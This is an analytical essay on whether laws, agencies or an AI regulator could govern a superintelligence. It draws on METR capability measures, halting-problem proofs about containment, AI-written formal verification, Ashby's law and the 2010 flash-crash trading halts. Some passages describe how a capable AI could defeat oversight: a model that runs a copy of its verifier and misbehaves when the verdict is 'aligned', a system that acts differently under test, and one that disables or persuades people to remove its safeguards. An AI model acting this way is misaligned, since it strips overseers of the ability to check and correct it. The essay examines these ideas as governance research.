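# Governing a superintelligence: whether human institutions could do it, and whether they would need another AI

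## What it would mean to govern a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans, and human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, though several of the largest AI companies are working towards one. People who think about AI policy disagree about whether laws, agencies, company boards and treaties could govern it. Some think human institutions are too slow and too limited, and that only another AI could keep up.

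The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that divide into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually produce the others.

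Each form of superintelligence creates a different problem for an overseer. If the system is only faster than humans, the overseer may reach the correct decision too late. If it is a large collective, it may produce more activity than any inspectorate could review, even if each piece is easy to follow. If its thinking is qualitatively better than ours, inspectors might not understand what they are looking at, even with unlimited time.

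*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the bar for superintelligence above whole organisations. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would do the work perhaps ten times faster. The report adds that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation limit every machine. These limits matter here because nobody could govern an omnipotent system.

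### How near the question is

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, given as the human time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours, and it is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

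In August 2025 METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its chart, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks, and progress on those with checkable answers is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled every four months. If that pace continued, and nobody knows whether it will, a 16-hour horizon would grow 64-fold while a legislature spent two years passing a law, reaching about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time human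 work.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

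A bigger doubt concerns what the tasks leave out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. When METR moved beyond checkable tasks and asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Some newer models have still improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Much of a regulator's work is designing tests and weighing arguments, so current models are worse at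 the regulating some people want them to do than at the programming they would supervise.

However, AI may speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The assessment found that capabilities there have been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. But METR (2026) judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research and development entirely by itself.

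### Rules for builders and control of the system

An institution is a lasting body or set of rules run by people, such as a legislature, agency, court, company board or treaty body. It can aim at two different things, regulation and control. Regulation consists of binding rules on those who build, own or use AI, with someone to check compliance and enforce them. Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop the AI system itself.

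A regulator can fine a company, withdraw its licence or prosecute its directors. These measures act on people, who have money and liberty to lose and who think at the same speed as the officials pursuing them. Control of the AI system itself depends on engineering, including how developers train it, what they let it reach and whether the off switch works. Legal power and technical control can exist without each other. A company in a country with no AI law might have perfect control of its system and use it to do harm. An agency might have every legal power it could want and order a shutdown that the company can no longer carry out.

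OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposes coordination among developers and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It lists the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe as a separate requirement and calls it an open research question. An inspectorate can require a company to have that ability but cannot supply it.

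Institutions can act before anyone builds the system, while developers are training and testing it, and once it is in operation. The OpenAI proposals include tools for each stage. A cap on how fast AI capability may grow each year, backed by tracking of computing power and energy use, applies before a system exists. Inspections, audits and safety tests apply during development, and restrictions on the degree of deployment apply once the system is in use.

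The speed of a superintelligence matters much more at some of these moments than at others. Before the system exists, its speed is not yet a factor. The legislature's opponents are companies, investors and rival states, all run by people, and it can certainly lose to them.

During testing, humans have the unusual advantage of being able to pause the system. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can slow a digital computer, halt it for any length of time, and save a system's entire state to restore later. Inspectors could in principle spend a month studying one answer while the system that gave it is paused. This works only if the developer really has control, the system does not behave differently under test, and competition allows the developer to wait that long.

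Once the system is in operation, it is hard to pause it while people decide what to do. Customers depend on it, copies may be running on many machines, and pausing it doesn't undo the effects of its past actions. At this stage the difference between human and machine speed matters, and the case for a machine regulator is strongest.

### The argument for a machine regulator

Set out in full, that case has five steps:

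1. A superintelligence acts faster than people can respond.
2. People cannot understand what it does well enough to judge it.
3. A regulator must match what it regulates in speed and understanding.
4. So the regulator must be an AI.
5. Such an AI can itself be trusted or governed.

The fourth step follows from the first three. The fifth is a separate claim that does not follow from the other four. A proposal to hand authority to an AI regulator (an AI system with part of a public authority's power to inspect, decide or enforce) needs all five to be true.

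The early steps make the last one harder to believe. If a government accepts them and appoints an AI regulator that matches the superintelligence in speed and understanding, people will be as unable to respond to the regulator in time, or judge its decisions, as they were with the superintelligence. By the rule in step 3, the regulator then needs its own regulator, and so on.

One obvious way out is to trust the regulator for some reason other than supervision. It might be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers or society intend, or corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown even when it could resist. Somebody would still have to establish that it has these qualities before depending on it. The other obvious way out is to have people govern a modest AI that in turn governs a stronger one. This gives up step 3 as a general rule, because a weaker party now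 governs a stronger one. Anyone who proposes it therefore has to explain why people could not sometimes govern a stronger AI themselves.

Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because people can sometimes judge a result without understanding it. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The checker is reliable, even though it is much simpler than the system that found the proof and doesn't understand the mathematics. An official who trusts the checker, and has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended claim, can accept a theorem whose proof no human has followed. But this works only if someone has written down exactly what counts as correct, and no comparable checker exists for whether a merger is fair or a military plan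 is wise.

### Speed of thought and speed of effect

Suppose a system thinks 50 times faster than people. It would do a year's worth of human thinking in 365 ÷ 50 = 7.3 days, about a week. During a two-year legislative process, it would do a century's worth. If an office closes at five on Friday and opens at nine on Monday, the system would do more than four months' worth in the 64 hours between.

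The factor of 50 is an assumption made for the calculation. METR's "several times faster" describes present agents on tasks they can complete, and at the tenfold speed that Genewein and colleagues suggest, the two-year process would be like twenty years for the AI. Much larger figures usually refer to components. Bostrom wrote on the website Edge in 2009 that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and his later book describes components ten million times faster. A mind built from such components would not necessarily think that much faster, because a thought may take any number of operations.

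Even a mind that is 50 times faster does not change the world 50 times faster, because most projects include waiting. Concrete sets, patients in a drug trial recover or fail to, a ship crosses an ocean. Suppose a fraction *p* of a project's duration is thinking and the rest is waiting that thought cannot shorten. Speeding up the thinking 50 times makes the whole project faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 50).

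Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If half the project is thinking, the whole project goes a little under 2 times faster. At 90% it goes about 8.5 times faster, and at 99% about 34 times. A small amount of unavoidable delay therefore removes much of the benefit of faster thinking. These figures are not firm limits, because a more capable system may also find a plan that involves less waiting.

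Writing software, breaking into computers, trading securities and sending persuasive messages all involve very little waiting. More worryingly, so does much of AI research. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a well-known forecasting scenario, lists factory construction times and regulations among the real-world limits on automation, then notes that AI systems improving one another inside a data centre avoid most of them. The result would be "a data center full of superintelligences" in a world that otherwise looked the same, so an agency watching for factories and robots would not notice the change.

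Regulations are on that list of limits. How much an institution's slowness matters depends heavily on who has to wait for whom. The slowness of law hampers an agency that has to keep up with a fast system, but not one whose permission the system's owner must get first, at least while the owner obeys. The permit takes two years however quickly the applicant thinks.

### The comparison with companies and states

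An old reply to the whole argument is that people already govern entities more capable than any one person. No finance ministry official could do, or even follow, everything a large bank does, yet governments regulate banks through licences, published accounts, outside auditors and personal liability for directors. States are more capable still, and they are partly accountable to courts and voters. If step 3 were strictly true, none of this could work, but it works at least some of the time.

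Governments can regulate large companies partly because large organisations are slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in at once, but the company as a whole did its thinking months or years earlier, when it wrote the procedures and hired the guard. A government can also decide rules in advance, and those rules may operate much faster than the government itself. When something happens that no one foresaw, a company has to deliberate through meetings and memos, and its regulator can deliberate at the same pace. A superintelligence could deliberate at machine speed, much faster than a human regulator.

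Adding members to an organisation also helps less than one might expect. PhilGoetz, a commenter on the reading guide, estimated that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of spreading and absorbing results. Others in the thread replied that the easy discoveries had been made first, and nobody there settled the question. Either way, people share knowledge slowly, through speech and text. Copies of an AI system could share what they learn directly, so this limit may be much weaker for them.

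A bank's staff can refuse an order, resign, or take documents to a journalist, and much of what regulators learn about misconduct comes from insiders acting on conscience or a grudge. Bostrom listed as an advantage of digital minds that copies could all have the same goals, but a workforce of identical copies may contain no dissenter to alert an outside inspector. The usual penalties may not carry over either. Prison deters a director who has only one life, but it is unclear what would deter a system that its owner can back up and restore.

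Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that also outperforms the large organisations that the comparison relies on, including regulators. Banks are somewhat abler than their inspectors, but both consist of people and work at human speed. Experience with governing banks carries over well to the companies that build AI. A court can still reach the address, directors and bank account of a company that owns a superintelligence. But the court can control the system only through the company, and only while the company can make the system do what the court orders.

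## Two mathematical arguments about regulators and what they regulate

Two mathematical results often come up in arguments about governing a superintelligence. Both are mathematically sound, but they settle much less about AI than people tend to think. The first, a proof from computability theory (the study of what computers can and cannot calculate), seems to show that nobody could ever contain such a system. The second, a law from cybernetics (the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication), seems to show that a regulator needs at least as much complexity as the thing it regulates, which is close to step 3 of the case for a machine regulator.

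### The halting problem

A computer program is a finite list of instructions that a machine applies to some input. Some programs eventually finish, or halt, while others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, a short program could test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether this program halts would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is true. Running the program may not settle the question, because however long it has run, it might still halt later.

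The halting problem is to write one program that, given any program and any input, correctly determines in finite time whether that program halts on that input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such program can exist.

The proof supposes that Halt exists. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, whose input is the text of some program P. Contrary first runs Halt to find out whether P would halt if it received its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts at once if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it loops if Halt predicts that it will halt, and halts if Halt predicts that it will loop. Halt is wrong either way, however it works and however fast it runs, so no program can do what Halt was supposed to do.

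### From halting to harm

The computer scientists Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to AI. They had already set out the argument in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). There they call a superintelligent machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to predict harm, and their proof shows that no program can do this correctly in every case:

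1. Suppose that a program called Harm exists. Given any program and any input, it always answers correctly whether running the one on the other would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, runs a routine that certainly harms people.
3. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
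4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm, without ever running HaltHarm itself. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it does not.
5. Harm therefore solves the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The third step works only if running T is itself harmless. If T could hurt someone while it ran, HaltHarm might do harm even though T never finished, and the verdict would no longer show whether T halts. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this assumption by treating T as a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and has no other contact with the world. Real computers do have other contact, if only by using electricity. But the assumption does little to weaken the proof, because the halting problem is just as unsolvable for programs that only do arithmetic.

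The argument is more doubtful when it moves from programs in general to a superintelligence. The preprint assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that a harmful routine is among the things it can execute. If the system runs whatever it receives, including HaltHarm, then no checker can predict harm correctly for every input. But a system that could run any program need not run all of them. If a superintelligence never executed a harmful routine, a checker that always answered "harmless" would be correct. The difficulty would be proving that a superintelligence would never execute one.

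Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result beyond harm. No general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that displaying superintelligence is a property that some programs have and others lack, so we may not know when a superintelligence has arrived.

### What the proof leaves open

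The theorem rules out a single checker that is always right about every program. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe, just as we can prove that a loop that counts to ten will halt, despite Turing's result.

A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with a given number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. The preprint reported that the best five-state machine then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody had proved whether about 40 others ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and showed, with a computer-checked proof, that the record holder is the five-state busy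 beaver.

A regulator also doesn't have to be right about every program. The definition of "containable" requires the strategy to let every harmless program run, but a cautious checker drops that requirement. It approves a program only when it has a proof of safety, so it rejects HaltHarm when nobody understands T. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, and the theorem implies only that it will reject some harmless ones. Drug regulators accept a similar drawback when they refuse medicines whose makers have not shown them to be safe.

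Computability theory doesn't determine how many harmless programs the checker would reject, and that number matters a great deal for a superintelligence. Nobody can currently prove that a large AI model will do no harm, so a checker that required such a proof would in practice ban them all.

The proof does not support the idea that the regulator should be an AI. A superintelligent checker is still a program, so Turing's argument applies to it just as it does to a human inspector following a procedure. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves argue that no AI could completely guarantee that another will never cause a catastrophe. If anything, the theorem counts against step 5, the claim that people could trust or govern an AI regulator, at least for anyone who wants a universal test of trustworthiness.

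Publicity for the paper claimed more than the paper did. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, reported that the team had shown it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". In the published abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues claim only that "total containment" is impossible in principle. Others do defend a broad conclusion, but on more grounds than this proof. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects arguments from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Within weeks of the 2021 paper, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts that there is a theorem here but denies that it precludes practical work on making future systems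 safe.

### Building systems that people can check

Such work could involve building only checkable systems instead of trying to check arbitrary ones, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept the impossibility result and give their own version of it, in which an adversarial model contains a copy of its verifier, runs it on itself, and misbehaves on at least one input if the verdict is "aligned". But they also show that developers could start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which would yield infinitely many systems that come with a proof.

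Their simplest design is a filter. A "judge" program examines each output before release, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless substitute, so it can never release an output that the judge would reject. This works only if the model finishes computing its answer, because the judge needs an output to examine. A single pass through a typical neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of operations. An AI agent runs the network in a loop and might not finish, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops it after a set number of steps.

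Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting does not make a system safe. A program can do a lot of damage before it stops. The filter also depends on its judge, and someone has to write one that recognises harmful outputs. For a system that proposes chemical syntheses or trading strategies, the harm may depend on events months later, which the judge would have to predict.

There is also an old objection that the impossibility proof does not apply to real machines, because it requires unlimited memory and every real computer has a finite amount. A closed machine with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* states, so if it runs for more than 2^*M* steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues reply that this does not help in practice. One megabit of memory already gives 2^1,000,000 states, and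 a computer that checked them all would have to be far larger than the one it was checking.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. Alfonseca and colleagues judged it useless for containing a superintelligence because it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. That restriction has since loosened considerably. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas such work used to take experts years.

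The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof-checking program Rocq checked them against the statements. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and along the way Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed.

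The proofs apply to a mathematical model in which each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed memory budget, on a RISC-V processor under Linux. They do not cover bugs outside the tested entry points. According to OpenNET, they also do not cover multithreaded code, code that links to other code as it runs, or processors that behave incorrectly.

In a similar project, described in *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which people can leave to the checker. People still have to trust the 26,000 or so lines of specifications and machine definitions that the proofs rest on, about one line for every 250 lines of proof. The quality of the prover hardly matters because, as Kleppmann (2025) observes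 in *Prediction*, an AI can "hallucinate nonsense" in a proof without doing any damage. The checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again.

Proof checkers, which were an exception to step 2, are also an exception to step 3, and they now work on a large scale. Their weak point is the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to simple programming exercises in a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions didn't state what the program's result should be. For those, the verifier had confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

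That method had never asked for such statements, so the figure shows less about Claude than about how little "verified" can mean. The group's own method always required a specification, yet 11 to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where the right answer is 7.

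Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should list the properties proved about a program instead of calling it "formally verified". The proofs need no human review, he writes, but the definitions and the model of the machine do. The software a verified program runs on can also fail. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how random tests of a verified compression program found a memory bug in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write and verify the program.

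Nobody can write a full specification of "does not harm people", so AI-written proofs might be more useful for the software around an AI, such as the operating system that isolates it or the gateway that limits what it can send. The specification for that software can be short, such as "no message leaves without a valid key", and an inspector could read it.

### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. According to the law, a regulator can keep something steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it faces.

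Suppose a dial has six positions, numbered 1 to 6. A gust of wind pushes the pointer to one of them, and a regulator who wants it at 1 can then respond once, either by leaving the pointer alone or by turning it three places. The best policy is to leave the pointer alone if it lands on 1, 2 or 3, and to turn it if it lands on 4, 5 or 6, which moves it to 1, 2 or 3. The pointer can still end up in three different positions, and no other policy leaves fewer.

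Simple counting explains why. With six disturbances and two responses, at least one response has to serve for three or more disturbances. Turning the pointer three places from different positions leaves it in different positions, and so does leaving it alone. Those three disturbances therefore produce three different outcomes. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses,

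on the condition that any one response, applied to different disturbances, gives different outcomes. To hold the pointer at 1 every time, the regulator would need six responses, which are turns of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 places.

An AI agency that can only issue a warning, a fine or a ban seems to be in trouble, because a superintelligence could do a practically unlimited number of things. Several writers have recently applied the law in this way. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for how companies should govern AI agents, argues that the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents and tools while human variety stays fixed. Unaided human oversight therefore "fails mathematically, not managerially". It sets a condition for deployment,

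*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents),

where *V* stands for variety and *G* for the factor by which software and procedures amplify what the human overseers can do. The company should compute the agents' peak variety and refuse to deploy them if it finds a gap.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more narrowly that a one-off audit cannot be the only form of oversight for a group of AI agents, because the agents constantly generate new behaviour. The paper describes this as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that a regulator must also respond in time. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard still fails if it responds too late. The paper also distinguishes the variety a system has from the variety it uses. Many agencies have broad legal powers that they almost never exercise, and unused powers do not count as variety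 in use.

The inequality in *The CASE Framework* is less exact than it looks. Ashby's law concerns the disturbances that would affect whatever the regulator is trying to protect, so the formula shouldn't use the total number of things an AI could do. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible sequences of action, more than any overseer has responses, but a bank that wants only to stop the agent from moving customers' money can treat nearly all of those sequences alike.

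### Locks and off switches

The counting bound also depends on its condition, which many real safeguards are designed to break. If the dial had a spring that returned the pointer to 1 from any position, the bound would not apply, because the regulator could use one response for all six disturbances and get the same outcome each time.

A locked door works in the same way. It stops burglars with very different plans, and it needs no model of those plans. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, whatever caused it. An off switch, a missing network cable or a withheld password could do this for an AI system. *The CASE Framework* also allows for this approach. Following the management theorist Stafford Beer, it suggests either amplifying the variety of the overseers, which might call for an AI regulator, or reducing the variety of the agents, which would not.

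The drawback is that the spring stops good movements of the pointer as well as bad ones. Similarly, a superintelligence with no power supply can't cure diseases. A government that wants some of the benefits has to allow some actions and block others, so it needs enough variety to tell them apart. It can choose how finely to sort them, though. A rule that lets an AI design drugs but not order materials is coarse and would block some useful work, but officials could enforce it without following the chemistry.

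Amplification can also be simple. Someone who sets a thermostat makes one decision, and the device then makes thousands of adjustments. In the same way, people could set the goal for an AI regulator that had all the variety it needed. This would formally satisfy Ashby's law, but the law doesn't guarantee that the regulator would pursue the goal it was given, which is the whole difficulty with step 5.

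### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", it would strongly support step 3, because officials who could not understand a superintelligence would have no model of it and so could not regulate it.

The theorem is narrower than its title. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it for regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Any of these that is as simple as possible must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, roughly a simplified copy that may treat many different states as one. The original version also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

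Such a model may contain very little, as the dial example shows. The regulator with two responses only has to detect whether the pointer is in the lower or upper half, so its "model" of the six-state system has two states, while the spring's has one. A simplified copy cannot have more states than the original, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a regulator must be as complex as the system it regulates, let alone as intelligent.

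Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that Conant and Ashby did not prove what their title claims, but only that good regulators without unnecessary complexity are models. Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every regulator. They count a device as a good regulator if, for some set of acceptable situations, it and its surroundings stay in that set once they are in it. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C would qualify. Under their theorem, an observer can always interpret such a device as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. But the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the device, and they may be trivial.

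*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also objects that the 1970 theorem relies on premises that rarely hold in practice. These critics are discussing biology and neural networks, but their objections apply at least as strongly to a government agency, because it never has perfect knowledge of a company's AI system and is certainly not the simplest regulator possible.

The comparison with doors and thermostats is seriously limited because a superintelligence, unlike wind, could study the device meant to control it. Ashby's counting assumes that every disturbance is on a list and each response has a fixed effect, whereas a superintelligence might find an action that is not on the list or learn to disable the device. The adversarial model that Melo and colleagues describe defeats its verifier in this way, by running a copy of it and doing the opposite of what the copy predicts.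 A simple safeguard can hold a much more capable system only while that system is unable to alter it, get around it or persuade someone to remove it. Neither theorem establishes whether people can build such a safeguard for a superintelligence, which is a question about engineering and security.

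## Automatic trading halts after the 2010 flash crash

Stock markets already use simple safeguards against systems much faster than the people in charge of them. Trading programs buy and sell in thousandths of a second, so nobody can examine each order before it takes effect. After the 2010 flash crash, US authorities wrote rules that let computers halt trading without waiting for a human decision. How well those rules have worked helps show whether slow institutions can govern fast systems.

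### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Staff of both agencies reconstructed the crash in a joint report, which is included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Stock prices had been falling all day over worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The order was worth about $4.1 billion, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline from the securities industry's trade body. The program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished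 selling in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume, but reduced their own holdings by only about 2,000 because they were mostly trading with each other. The higher volume made the selling program sell faster. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

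The price then fell another 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, according to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade. The drop set off an automatic check that paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

A single episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But prices were already rising while the selling program was still running, which it did until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the big seller stopping. The five-second pause was long enough for buyers' programs to place new orders, but far too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong.

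The pause applied only in Chicago, and individual stocks in New York were still falling. Many firms' systems had switched themselves off when prices began to behave strangely, which left some stocks with almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers had posted only because they had to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, and a few other stocks sold for $100,000. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell as low as nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Most prices had recovered by 3:00, and the Dow finished about 3% down. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

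The agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May, their main report on 30 September and an advisory committee's recommendations on 18 February 2011. The main report came 147 days after the crash. If the Chicago exchange had needed to understand the crash before pausing trading, its five-second pause would have come far too late.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Within weeks, exchanges began to pause individual stocks for five minutes after sudden price moves. In April 2011, exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, filed a plan to replace those pauses with a more elaborate system, Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC approved the plan as a pilot on 31 May 2012, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*. The SEC made it permanent in 2019 with its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*.

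The system sets a band around each stock's recent price and forbids trades outside it. The middle of the band is the mean price of eligible trades over the past five minutes, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains. The band extends 5% either way for shares in the largest companies and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. It is wider for very low-priced stocks and at certain times of day.

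Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the past five minutes, so exchanges may execute trades only between $47.50 and $52.50. A faulty program sends an order to sell 100,000 shares at any price. Buyers want 20,000 shares at prices from $49.90 down to $47.50, and the next bid is one cent, as it was for some stocks in 2010. The exchange executes the first 20,000 and stops. Without the price limits, the next share would sell for a cent. The remaining 80,000 stay on offer at $47.50, which puts the stock in a "limit state". If buyers take all of them within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels, trading continues. Otherwise, under the LULD Plan, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges.

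Since 1988, the US has also had a rule that halts the whole market after a very large fall. In 2010 the lowest trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the index did not reach on 6 May. In 2012 the SEC approved new triggers based on the S&P 500. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two triggers apply only until 3:25 p.m. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point in the flash crash, so the new rule would have halted the market that afternoon. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% trigger stopped trading on four separate days.

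Nobody at the SEC had to decide anything on those four days. Officials, exchanges and brokers had argued about the right percentages years earlier, at the usual pace of public rule-making, and the exchanges' computers only had to compare two numbers. This division of labour avoids much of the speed problem in step 1 of the case for a machine regulator. It also suggests that the requirement in step 4 is too strong. The enforcer has to be automatic, but it does not have to be intelligent, and people can check its arithmetic.

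### The audit trail

Explaining a crash has proved much harder to speed up. In 2010 investigators had to piece together records that many exchanges and brokers kept in different formats. Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track every order from the customer to the final trade. It adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016. Brokers began reporting stock trades in June 2020, and the last phase, which added customer information, took effect in 2024.

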